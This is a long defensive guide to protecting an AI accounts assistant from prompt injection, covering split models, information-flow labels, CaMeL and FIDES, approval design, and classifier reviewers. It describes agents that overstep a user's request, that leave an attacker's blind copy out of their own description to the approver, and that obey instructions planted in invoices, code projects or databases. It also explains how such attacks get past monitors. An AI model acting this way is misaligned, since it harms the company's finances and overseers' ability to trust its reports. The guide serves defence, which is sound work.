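The accounts assistant's work is easy to divide between models because most invoices contain the same few facts. The operator can give the text and page images from the confined parser to a reader, a model without tools or memory. The reader handles one invoice at a time and returns five fields. The harness checks each field and passes it to a separate model that can use the ledger and prepare payments but never sees the invoice.

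| Field | What the harness checks | What a false value could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier number | The supplier is in the ledger | Charge the invoice to another supplier's account |
| Invoice number | It has at most 20 letters and digits | Make a duplicate invoice look new |
| Amount | It is a positive number below a set limit | Overcharge the company |
| Due date | It is a valid date within the next year | Bring a payment forward |
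| Bank account number | It has the right length and check digits | Name the attacker's account |

If an invoice contains an instruction to email the ledger to a stranger, the reader may try to obey it, but it has no tools and can return only the five fields. The harness rejects any other output and refers the invoice to a clerk. The operator should keep the invoice number short and disallow spaces in it, since an attacker could use a long text field to send instructions to the second model.

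A false bank account number still passes through. A thief who takes over a supplier's mailbox can replace the account number on a genuine invoice with their own. The thief's account is real, so its number has the right length and correct check digits. The invoice needs no hidden instructions, and the reader copies the number correctly. If the second model can update the ledger from this field, it will save the thief's account as the supplier's.

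The simplest solution is for the payment tool to take the supplier number and look up the account on the verified list, instead of using the account number from the invoice. Quarkslab's medical tool could look up the logged-in patient in much the same way, without accepting a patient number. The harness can compare the invoice's account number with the verified one and alert a clerk if they differ. If other tools need the invoice's number, the harness has to keep it labelled with its origin. Willison says CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that checks where data goes at each step, addresses a flaw in his own two-model design.

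The operator has to apply the same division to the other sources. For emails, the reader could choose a category from a fixed list, such as "invoice", "payment query" or "change of details", and the harness could send a standard reply. The second model must not read free-text notes in the ledger, because they may contain text from outsiders. The reader can still summarize an unusual email for a clerk, but the harness should display the summary as plain text so that the browser doesn't load any images.

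This version of the assistant can't negotiate with a supplier or act on an unexpected request in an email, so the clerks will have to do that work. The assistant can still process ordinary invoices.

### Whether to deploy such an agent at all

AI Now, a research institute that studies the social consequences of AI, took a much stricter position in 2026. It advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data and can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, including the computer it runs on and remote services. It gives the same advice if an automated process uses the agent's output without sanitising it, or if that output informs security or safety-critical decisions.

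AI Now bases this advice partly on a proof-of-concept attack by two of its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf. In the attack, a user asks a coding agent to check an untrusted software project for security problems, and instructions hidden in the project lead the agent to run an attacker's commands on the user's computer. The attack worked on agents from Anthropic and OpenAI despite their existing protections, but it doesn't measure how often such attacks would succeed.

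The institute argues that developers can't fix the problem in the model, for the same reason David C gives. It also doesn't accept human approval as a general solution, because people under time pressure may approve requests without examining them properly. It advises organisations not to use AI agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure.

The Frontier Model Forum argues for accepting limited risk. An injection might do little harm if the agent runs in a tight sandbox with few permissions, but the same injection could cause a serious leak if the agent has broad access to files and credentials. The Forum's brief suggests that banning agents from combining all three parts of the trifecta may be useful for higher-risk uses, and it asks companies to weigh security against usability for other uses. It recommends several layers of protection, including limits outside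 the model and classifiers that detect attacks. It shares some of AI Now's doubts about human approval, which may create only an illusion of oversight if people click through the requests.

Companies that develop agents obviously stand to gain from this argument, but it is reasonable where an operator can list the worst results and tolerate them. That is very difficult with a coding agent that can run any command, and AI Now's advice is convincing for such an agent when the computer also holds valuable credentials. An agent with a few specialised tools is much easier to assess.

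AI Now's advice would rule out the original accounts assistant, which reads strangers' emails and can reach the payment system. The divided version comes much closer to following it, because the reader can't reach any sensitive system and the harness checks the reader's output before another program uses it. An attacker could still get the company to overpay a supplier on the verified list. The company might accept that risk for small invoices, where it could probably recover the money, and have staff check larger ones.

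## Make permission depend on where the data came from

After the operator divides the accounts assistant, the bank account number is still the most dangerous field the reader can return. An ordinary rule can't distinguish a supplier's new account number that the clerk typed into the chat from a thief's number that the model copied out of an invoice, because both requests name the same tool and both numbers are valid.

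The gate could distinguish the two if each value came with a record of its origin. Information-flow control is based on this idea. The harness labels data by origin and sensitivity and uses the labels to restrict where the data may go.

### Labels and the rule for combining them

Much of the theory dates from the 1970s. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) set out a general model in which every piece of data has a label, and an ordering of the labels determines where the data may flow. Confidentiality labels record who may read the data. Kenneth Biba developed a similar scheme for integrity, in which labels record how trustworthy the data is, so that unreliable data can't corrupt important records. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) shows that both kinds of label are useful for agents.

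The simplest integrity labels are T for trusted and U for untrusted. When a program combines two values, the result takes the more restrictive label. The symbol ⊔, pronounced "join", stands for this operation:

label(result) = label(a) ⊔ label(b)

Combining two pieces of trusted data gives a trusted result (T ⊔ T = T), but combining trusted data with untrusted data gives an untrusted result (T ⊔ U = U). A confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers, and joining two lists keeps only the people on both. If Ann and Ben may read a contract, and Ben and Cara may read the payment history, only Ben may read a summary of the two.

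The harness checks the labels when the model requests a tool call. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies, which for a call to tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ are:

- Integrity: allow the call only if label(f) ⊔ label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) = T.
- Confidentiality: allow the call only if every recipient is a permitted reader of every argument it sends.

Here label(f) is the label of the model's decision to call the tool, which depends on what the model had read by then. A consequential call may run only if untrusted data influenced neither the choice of tool nor any argument. Under the confidentiality policy, information may go only to people who were entitled to read everything it came from. This policy doesn't prevent injection by itself. A stranger's email could still prompt the assistant to send a message, but the message could contain only what its recipient was already allowed to read.

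Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, require trusted software outside the model to label data according to the channel it came through, so that an attacker cannot change a label by changing the text. An email from outside is labeled as external even if it claims to be from the finance director.

The combining rule is very restrictive when applied to language models. Nobody can reliably trace which words in a model's input influenced its output, so the harness has to give the output the join of all the input labels. Once the model has read an invoice, every action it requests is labeled untrusted, including the ones the clerk wanted. CaMeL and FIDES, the two best-known systems of this kind, avoid this by hiding untrusted values from the model that chooses the tools.

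### How CaMeL runs a request

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It adds labels and policies to Willison's division between a privileged and a quarantined model. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, which would work as follows if a clerk asked the accounts assistant to pay the latest invoice from an invented supplier, Harlow Paper:

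1. The privileged model receives the clerk's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the invoice, extracts the amount and prepares a payment to Harlow Paper.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from the invoice, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a set form, such as a number.
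4. The interpreter stores the value with a record of its sources and its permitted readers. Anything the program computes from the value inherits this record.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short Python function that examines the tool, the arguments and their records, and then allows or denies the call.

The policies are necessary because a fixed plan doesn't protect the values that pass between its steps. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a program that reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in the messages, and sends Bob a note about a meeting. Someone who posts in the channel may get the quarantined model to return a different address. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients would block the note.

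*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines two parts of CaMeL's guarantee. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent can make only the tool calls set out in a plan that depends on the user's instruction and other trusted information. The second is that the interpreter enforces the policies on every call. Without any policies, only the first part remains, and an invoice could supply the account number for a payment already in the plan.

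### What CaMeL achieved in tests, and at what cost

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, without any attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. CaMeL completed 49 tasks, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks, which most resemble the accounts assistant's work. The researchers also ran their own extension of CaMeL on the same tasks. In 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under both systems. A stronger model would probably write better plans. In another 17 tasks, both systems blocked the plan. A stronger model may not help there if the task itself requires sending untrusted data somewhere the policy forbids.

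Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent delegates work to several others, running each model on 949 tasks with injected instructions. The average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL and 0.2 percent when every agent used it. For GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable of the five, the rate fell from 36.1 to 0.5 percent. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that stronger attacks than the benchmark's might succeed.

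The researchers had set no policies, so the low rates are due to the fixed plans alone and don't show how well CaMeL protects the values inside a permitted call. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that keeps revising its attacks against each defence, provides some evidence of that. CaMeL and another system, ROPE, were the most robust defences in its tests. Both restrict where tool arguments may come from instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

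CaMeL makes agents less capable and slower. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, it reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the same five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The operator also has to document the exact format of every tool's results, because the privileged model writes code to handle results it will never see. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL ran significantly slower than lighter defences. The privileged model has to write a whole program, sometimes rewrite it after an error, and wait for the quarantined model to process untrusted results.

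### How FIDES differs

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, works more like an ordinary agent. The model chooses one step at a time and can look at the results before choosing the next.

The harness keeps a label for everything the model has read so far. If a tool returns a value with a more restrictive label, the harness stores the value and shows the model only a variable name. The model can still read the trusted parts of the result, and it can pass the variable to another tool without opening it. It can also query a quarantined model about the contents, and the harness hides the answer in another variable.

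Sometimes the next step depends on what a variable contains. The model can then open the variable, but the harness treats everything it does afterwards as influenced by untrusted data and blocks any tool that requires a trusted decision. CaMeL's privileged model can't do this, because it has to anticipate every branch when it writes the program.

FIDES can also include a value's type in its label. A yes-or-no answer is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy may let the model read one and continue to act. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user wants the agent to create a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting. The model learns only whether the email asks for one. If it does, the model creates the event from a variable that contains the date and participants, without reading the variable's contents.

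Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, repeating each test five times. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injected tasks, excluding cases that the researchers discarded because the benchmark had scored them wrongly. FIDES carried out 21 with its policies switched off and none with them on. The benchmark scored three attacks on the full system as successful, but the researchers rejected all three after examining them.

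Task completion varied greatly with the type of work. These are the percentages of tasks that agents completed without attacks, using OpenAI's o1 reasoning model:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with labels and policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack messages | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

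Hiding untrusted values recovers much of what a plain labelling system loses, except on the travel tasks, where many of the tools were allowed to run after the agent had read untrusted text. But FIDES still completed far fewer banking tasks than an agent with no protection. Both models date from 2024, and a current model might use the variables better. Costa and colleagues did not measure how many more tokens or how much more time the system uses. They acknowledge that each question to the quarantined model adds a step and that they had not tried to make the system efficient.

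### What the FIDES guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that the agent never directly sends confidential data to a place where an attacker can observe it. The property doesn't cover what an attacker can infer from which tools the agent calls, or when. For example, if the accounts assistant emails a supplier only when the company is short of cash, the supplier can infer the shortage from receiving an email. The researchers considered a stronger guarantee that would cover such inferences, but the harness would then have to block nearly all outside communication after the agent had read anything confidential.

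The finding of zero successful attacks also depends on the policies tested. For sending money and changing a user's details, the harness checked only whether the model had chosen the tool without reading untrusted data, and ignored the labels on the arguments. A thief's account number could therefore pass from an invoice into a hidden variable, and then into a payment, without breaking the policy. This policy is weaker than the basic integrity policy that Costa and colleagues state earlier in the paper, and an operator who copied it would leave the accounts assistant open to this obvious fraud.

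### The accounts assistant with labels

Nikolaou and colleagues include a much stricter rule among their examples, which forbids any payment whose recipient or amount is untrusted. It would stop the thief, but it would also stop the assistant from paying ordinary invoices, because the amount always comes from the invoice. The operator therefore needs a separate rule for each field:

| Field | What the policy accepts |
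|---|---|
| New bank account in the ledger | A number the clerk has entered in the logged-in session |
| Account that receives a payment | The supplier's entry on the verified list |
| Amount of a payment | The figure on the invoice, under an approved exception |
| Recipient of an email | An address from the supplier's verified record |

Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to update Harlow Paper's record from its latest invoice, and a thief has put a new account number on that invoice. The number has the label U, so the harness will not save it as the supplier's bank account, even if the invoice contains no hidden instructions.

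The exception for the amount is harder to write safely. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, offers a suitable method, a typed release, which lets one checked value from an untrusted source into one particular field. The rule is:

W ↛ X unless W → D → X

Content an attacker could have written (W) may influence a protected field (X) only through a release for that field (D). For example, a release for the amount can't be used to fill in the account number. A model may propose the value, but ordinary code has to check it and issue the release.

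For the accounts assistant, the code might issue a release only if the amount is below 2,000 pounds and matches a purchase order the company wrote itself. The finance manager should approve this exception in advance, since it sets how much the company can pay based on information from a stranger. The harness refers any other amount to a member of staff.

A payment to Harlow Paper would then go through. The clerk named the supplier, so the name is trusted, and so is the account that the payment tool finds on the verified list. The release allows the amount.

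A small change in the request can break this. If the clerk says only "pay this invoice", the supplier's name comes from the invoice too. Under the combining rule, whatever the tool looks up with that name gets the label U, even an account from the verified list. This is correct, because the invoice determines which supplier the company will pay. The operator could write a second exception, but it is easier to have the clerk pick the supplier from a menu.

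Santos-Grueiro's system also checks whether a call should happen at all. The harness issues a permission that works once, for one exact action, so an invoice can't cause the same payment to run twice. In 400 trials with coding agents, no unauthorised action got through, and the agents safely completed 231 tasks. Of the other 169 trials, the system couldn't interpret the model's output in 73, it had no authorisation for the proposed change in 61, and the agent made an authorised change that didn't solve the task in 35. Santos-Grueiro evaluated his own design. It guarantees that the tool performs exactly the action the policy authorised, provided every route to the tool goes through the gate, but not that the action was a good idea.

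### False data and choices that depend on it

A dishonest supplier can deliver 100 boxes of paper and bill for 110 without injecting any instruction, and the assistant may pay without anyone breaking a policy. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) treats manipulated judgement as a separate problem from forbidden data flows, and tracking the data solves only the problem of forbidden flows. If the purchase order was for 100 boxes, the harness would catch the overcharge by comparing the supplier's invoice with the company's own record.

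The quarantined model can also give a wrong answer. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could make it return an empty summary. They suggest requiring trusted arguments where this matters, or showing users which text is untrusted. Bhattarai and Vu defend the narrower aim of stopping actions that the policy forbids, and accept that someone with permission to send email can still send a harmful one. That aim is reasonable, but operators should ask which of these problems a vendor's "guarantee" covers.

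Untrusted values can also influence which permitted action the agent takes. If a clerk asks the assistant to pay urgent invoices today and the rest on Friday, every supplier has a reason to write "urgent" on its invoices. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a failure of CaMeL, because the user's request allowed both outcomes. An operator can judge the risk by asking whether every branch would be acceptable if an attacker chose it, as early payment probably would be.

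Restricting an answer to yes or no, as FIDES can, doesn't remove this risk. Such an answer is unlikely to carry an injection, as Costa and colleagues say, but it can still be false. If the question is whether the goods have arrived, a false yes could cost the company the full price. The assistant should get that answer from the warehouse.

### Labels that spread

Combining values can only make labels more restrictive. If the assistant adds one untrusted amount to the month's spending, the total becomes untrusted, and so does any budget calculated from it. After a year, very little in the accounts might still count as trusted. The ordinary agent with labels in the FIDES tests had this problem within single tasks, so it completed only 17.1 percent of the Slack tasks.

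Finer labels help. The harness can label each field of an email separately, so that an untrusted subject line doesn't make a reliable timestamp untrusted too. Integrity labels can also list everyone who could have written a value, so the operator can distinguish a figure that only Harlow Paper could have supplied from one that anyone could have. Better models also help. FIDES completed 41 percent of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68 percent with o1.

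Other restrictions are unavoidable. Costa and colleagues found that 43.8 percent of the banking tasks required the agent to read data before it could know which steps to take, compared with 5 percent of the office tasks. Some of the banking tasks told the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it. A system that prevents untrusted files from directing the agent has to refuse these tasks, unless the user can establish that the file is trustworthy. An operator can estimate the loss in advance by sorting a month of real requests by whether the agent must read data before it can know the steps. The accounts assistant should lose little, since most invoices need the same steps.

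### Policies that someone must write

Labels are useful only if somebody assigns them correctly and writes the policies that use them. For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues assigned one of three policies to each of 27 tools. They labelled a field untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, which made sense for a test but would be a poor rule for a company. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction, which it judged from amounts and dates that counted as trusted. In a real bank account, anyone who sends a payment chooses its amount, so an attacker could influence that decision.

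Santos-Grueiro deals with incomplete policies by rejecting any field that the policy doesn't mention. If someone forgets to include a field, some legitimate work stops, and the operator soon finds out. Rejecting unmentioned fields doesn't help when someone has written an exception too broadly.

Some sensible policies concern the order of several actions, such as a rule that staff must verify a new bank account before the next payment to that supplier. CaMeL can't easily express such rules because its policies examine one call at a time. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, can check them before any tool runs. It converts the program into a simplified model of every path the program could take, then searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of the problem and tries to repair the program.

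The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts, including one that disconnected a computer before anyone had approved it. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the rules to illustrate what CaMeL can't express, so the comparison gives little indication of how often real plans are unsafe. CaMeLoT also can't replace the checks at the time of each call. It fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo, and the others depended at least partly on facts that aren't known in advance, such as who can read a shared file.

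### Tools that lose labels

A label protects a value only while every program that handles the value preserves the label. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how this protection can fail, using three agents that each used CaMeL correctly. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a notification agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to email the information to an outside address. The coordinator's program inserted the untrusted summary into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so it also sent the email.

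Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives the agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any that depend on a tool's output. The other carries untrusted values with their labels, and the receiving agent's privileged model never receives these values. None of the attacks in their benchmark succeeded against this version. It reduced the task success rate on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

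The supplier ledger can lose labels in the same way if it stores notes as plain text. The operator could add a column recording where each entry came from. Until then, the harness should treat every free-text note as untrusted, as Santos-Grueiro recommends for copied text that an agent reads again. Exporting the ledger to a spreadsheet and importing it back would erase the labels. Code that took over a parser inside the harness could also rewrite them.

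A person can erase a label too. If the harness refuses to save the account number from an invoice, a hurried clerk may type the number into the chat. The harness then labels it as the clerk's own input and saves it.

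## Decide who approves the remaining actions

Narrow permissions, a divided agent and labels leave fewer actions that need approval, but some remain, such as a new bank account for a supplier or an invoice that matches no purchase order. Approval is useful only if the approver would refuse an action that an attacker had caused. For example, a clerk who retypes an invoice's account number in the chat has approved that number without checking it. Whether an approver would refuse depends on what they know and how many requests they have already answered that day.

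### What an approver needs to know

To catch an injected action, an approver needs to know what the user asked for, exactly what the action will do, and where its values came from.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the accounts assistant's work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor the summary totals only. An injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. An approver who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse.

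The researchers showed requests to 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions with one of four designs. Half of the requests were harmful.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
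| The same facts, plus one sentence stating the combined effect, linked to the relevant steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, though the last improvement may be due to chance, because only 20 people used each design. Even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. Half the requests they reviewed were attacks, and a clerk who sees one attack a year will probably be less alert.

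The harness has to write the description that the approver reads, because a misled agent may describe its action wrongly. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models as approvers. In one case, an agent emailed a report to the user's boss as requested, but added a blind copy to an attacker and left that out of its description. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read a card that trusted software had built from the actual tool call. Across all the attacks, the models refused 30 percent when they read the description and 98 percent when they read the card. With the card, they also refused 16 percent of the harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how often a human approver would notice the extra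 recipient.

European rules for remote payments already require something similar. The code that approves a payment must be tied to the amount and payee shown to the payer, and changing either invalidates the code.

An approver may be unable to judge a shell command even from its exact text, because the effect depends on the code that the command runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first runs each command in a sandbox and gives a report of the effects to the approver, a language model. In tests with harmful code hidden inside a tool, harm occurred in 7.8 percent of the tasks with this system, compared with 71.6 percent without any approval. The approver wrongly blocked 1.0 percent of matching harmless tasks when it had the report and 61.8 percent without it.

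Nobody can try out a payment and then undo it. A change to a ledger is much easier to preview, because the harness can display the current value beside the new one.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

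### Each action, the whole plan, or a model's review

A person who approves each action can stop any of them. But the requests come so often that people stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission prompts switched off, which is better evidence of fatigue.

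Some harnesses let users save an approval and apply it to later calls. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure. A harness shouldn't treat them as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future.

Approving a plan takes one decision for many steps, and people seem to take that decision more seriously than approving individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual requests. Many who rejected plans may have wanted a different solution, so the difference isn't evidence that users would notice an attack. The greater weakness is that a fixed plan doesn't protect the values passed between its steps, so a new account number, for example, needs separate approval.

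A model can also review the actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that in commercial agents this is often the only alternative to constantly asking the user for approval, and that users may have little or no control over the reviewing model.

If the model passes difficult cases to a person, the outcome still depends on that person's judgement. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. In one group, a model reviewed every action first and correctly referred all seven to the participants, who then approved 46 percent of them. Participants who had to decide on all 18 actions themselves approved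 40 percent of the seven.

Participants in a third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan tested an agent that did too much on its own initiative, without any attacker. But the accounts assistant's operator can also expect to be tempted to choose "ask" for everything, and should use it only where a person will have something to check.

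### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. To justify the change, Anthropic published a comparison of the classifier with human reviewers.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved.

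The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6 percent), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only 6 that a tester had blocked. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked 943 commands, hardly more than the classifier alone, and let 110 through.

Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't fully explain why testers missed so many, since they approved about five out of six dangerous commands even near the start.

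Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026, but only those that its safety systems had flagged and that came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. An action counted as seriously harmful if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

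These percentages come only from sessions that had already raised an alarm, so they don't apply to ordinary sessions. People also chose their own mode and may have used each mode for different work, so the classifier may not have caused the difference.

The study of testers is a much better comparison, since both reviewers faced the same commands. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands either reviewer blocked, so a reviewer who blocked everything would have had a perfect score.

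Neither 13.6 nor 89 percent is a sound estimate for the accounts assistant, mainly because the kind of command is different. An approver can recognise a clearly dangerous command from its text, but a request to save a thief's account number looks like routine work, and even an attentive clerk could approve it.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than asking people to approve action after action, but points out that it still missed 11 percent. He worries more about an agent that follows an attacker's instructions than about one that does damage by accident. Anthropic commissioned separate tests of injection, and Willison wants more independent confirmation of the results. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

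### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes how the harness allows many actions without sending them to the classifier: tools that only read or search, calls that match the user's own narrow rules, and file edits inside the project. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results, which could contain an attacker's text. If text on a web page leads the agent to upload a password file, the classifier can still judge that nobody asked for the upload. The harness also withholds the agent's explanations, so that a misled agent can't use them to justify a bad action. When Anthropic included the tool results and explanations, the classifier got worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's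 request. When Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

Each action first gets a quick yes-or-no judgement, which leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the model considers the same information again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic published the error rates for the quick judgement alone and for the full process:

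| Test set | Error | Quick judgement | Full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17 percent amounts to about nine actions, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

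Anthropic later hardened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

An independent test produced much worse figures. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code requests whose purpose was clear but whose permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions that exceeded that scope. More than a third of all changes were edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't review. Among the actions it did review, it missed 70.3 percent of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the acceptable ones. The researchers attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17 percent to their deliberately ambiguous tasks. They ran the test by April 2026, before Anthropic announced its later improvements.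 Operators can still conclude that a vague request gives the classifier little to compare an action with.

A separate scan checks each file, web page or other tool result for attempts to redirect the agent before the agent reads it. If the scan finds one, the harness adds a warning but still passes the text to the agent. To succeed, an injection must mislead the agent, either undetected or despite the warning, into an action that the classifier accepts. Anthropic argues that getting past both the scan and the classifier is significantly harder than getting past either one alone.

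This is a sound defence against injected instructions, but it would do little about a false account number on an otherwise normal invoice. Such an invoice contains no instruction for the scan to detect. The classifier receives the clerk's request to update Harlow Paper's record and a tool call that does so. This input shows that the clerk didn't type the number, but not whether it came from an invoice or from the company's verified list. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier lacks this information and accepts that in return for better resistance to injection.

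An operator who builds a similar reviewer could avoid part of the loss by giving it the labels without the text. The label "from an outside invoice" gives the reviewer the information it needs and contains nothing an attacker wrote.

### When acceptable steps add up to harm

A reviewer who judges one action at a time can approve every step of an attack. In the auditor example, copying rows into a file and sending a file to the auditor are both ordinary work. The harm comes from doing both after the user asked for totals only.

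Anthropic's design partly answers this objection. The classifier treats chained commands as one action. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier is meant to judge what the program does. Its input also includes earlier tool calls. When an agent delegates work to another agent, the classifier checks the task beforehand and the second agent's full history afterwards, although a problem in the history leads only to a warning. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

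But the classifier doesn't receive the results of the earlier calls, so its input may show that the agent copied part of a file but not what that part contained. Willison describes a harder case, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download extra files with a second package before running the tests, and the second package steals data. Every step looks like normal preparation. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent the theft, and Anthropic doesn't claim to eliminate the risk.

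Hossain and colleagues give this job to ordinary software, which records what each file was made from and checks that record against the user's restrictions before anything leaves. In 120 runs with malicious content, a small model carried out 52 harmful actions without this check and 6 with it. The check found 95 percent of the violations visible in the action itself, but 86 percent of those that depended on earlier steps.

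People also missed some violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such harmful requests when shown the full log, and 7 of 30 when shown the sentence that stated the combined effect. The harness should therefore trace these chains itself where it can, and either block the action or show the approver the relevant steps.

### One approval request for changed bank details

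The accounts assistant's operator should have a person approve each change to a supplier's bank details, because these changes are rare and a wrong one can cost the company every later payment to that supplier. The operator can do this and still use an automatic reviewer. Claude Code, for example, applies the operator's deny rules and explicit ask rules before its classifier, so a person still decides the actions the operator has reserved.

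When the assistant tries to change Harlow Paper's account, the harness stops the call and builds this request:

| Line | What the approver sees | Where the harness gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Update Harlow Paper's record from its latest invoice", typed by a named clerk | The logged-in session |
| Effect | All future payments to Harlow Paper will go to a different account | A fixed sentence for this tool |
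| Old account | The full number and the date staff verified it | The verified list |
| New account | The full number | The stored tool call |
| Source | A PDF invoice that arrived by email, written outside the company | The label on the number |
| Related changes | The assistant changed this supplier's email address six days ago | The ledger's change log |

The request leaves out the assistant's explanation and any free text from the invoice, because an attacker could have influenced either. The line for related changes may help the approver notice an attack that began a week earlier.

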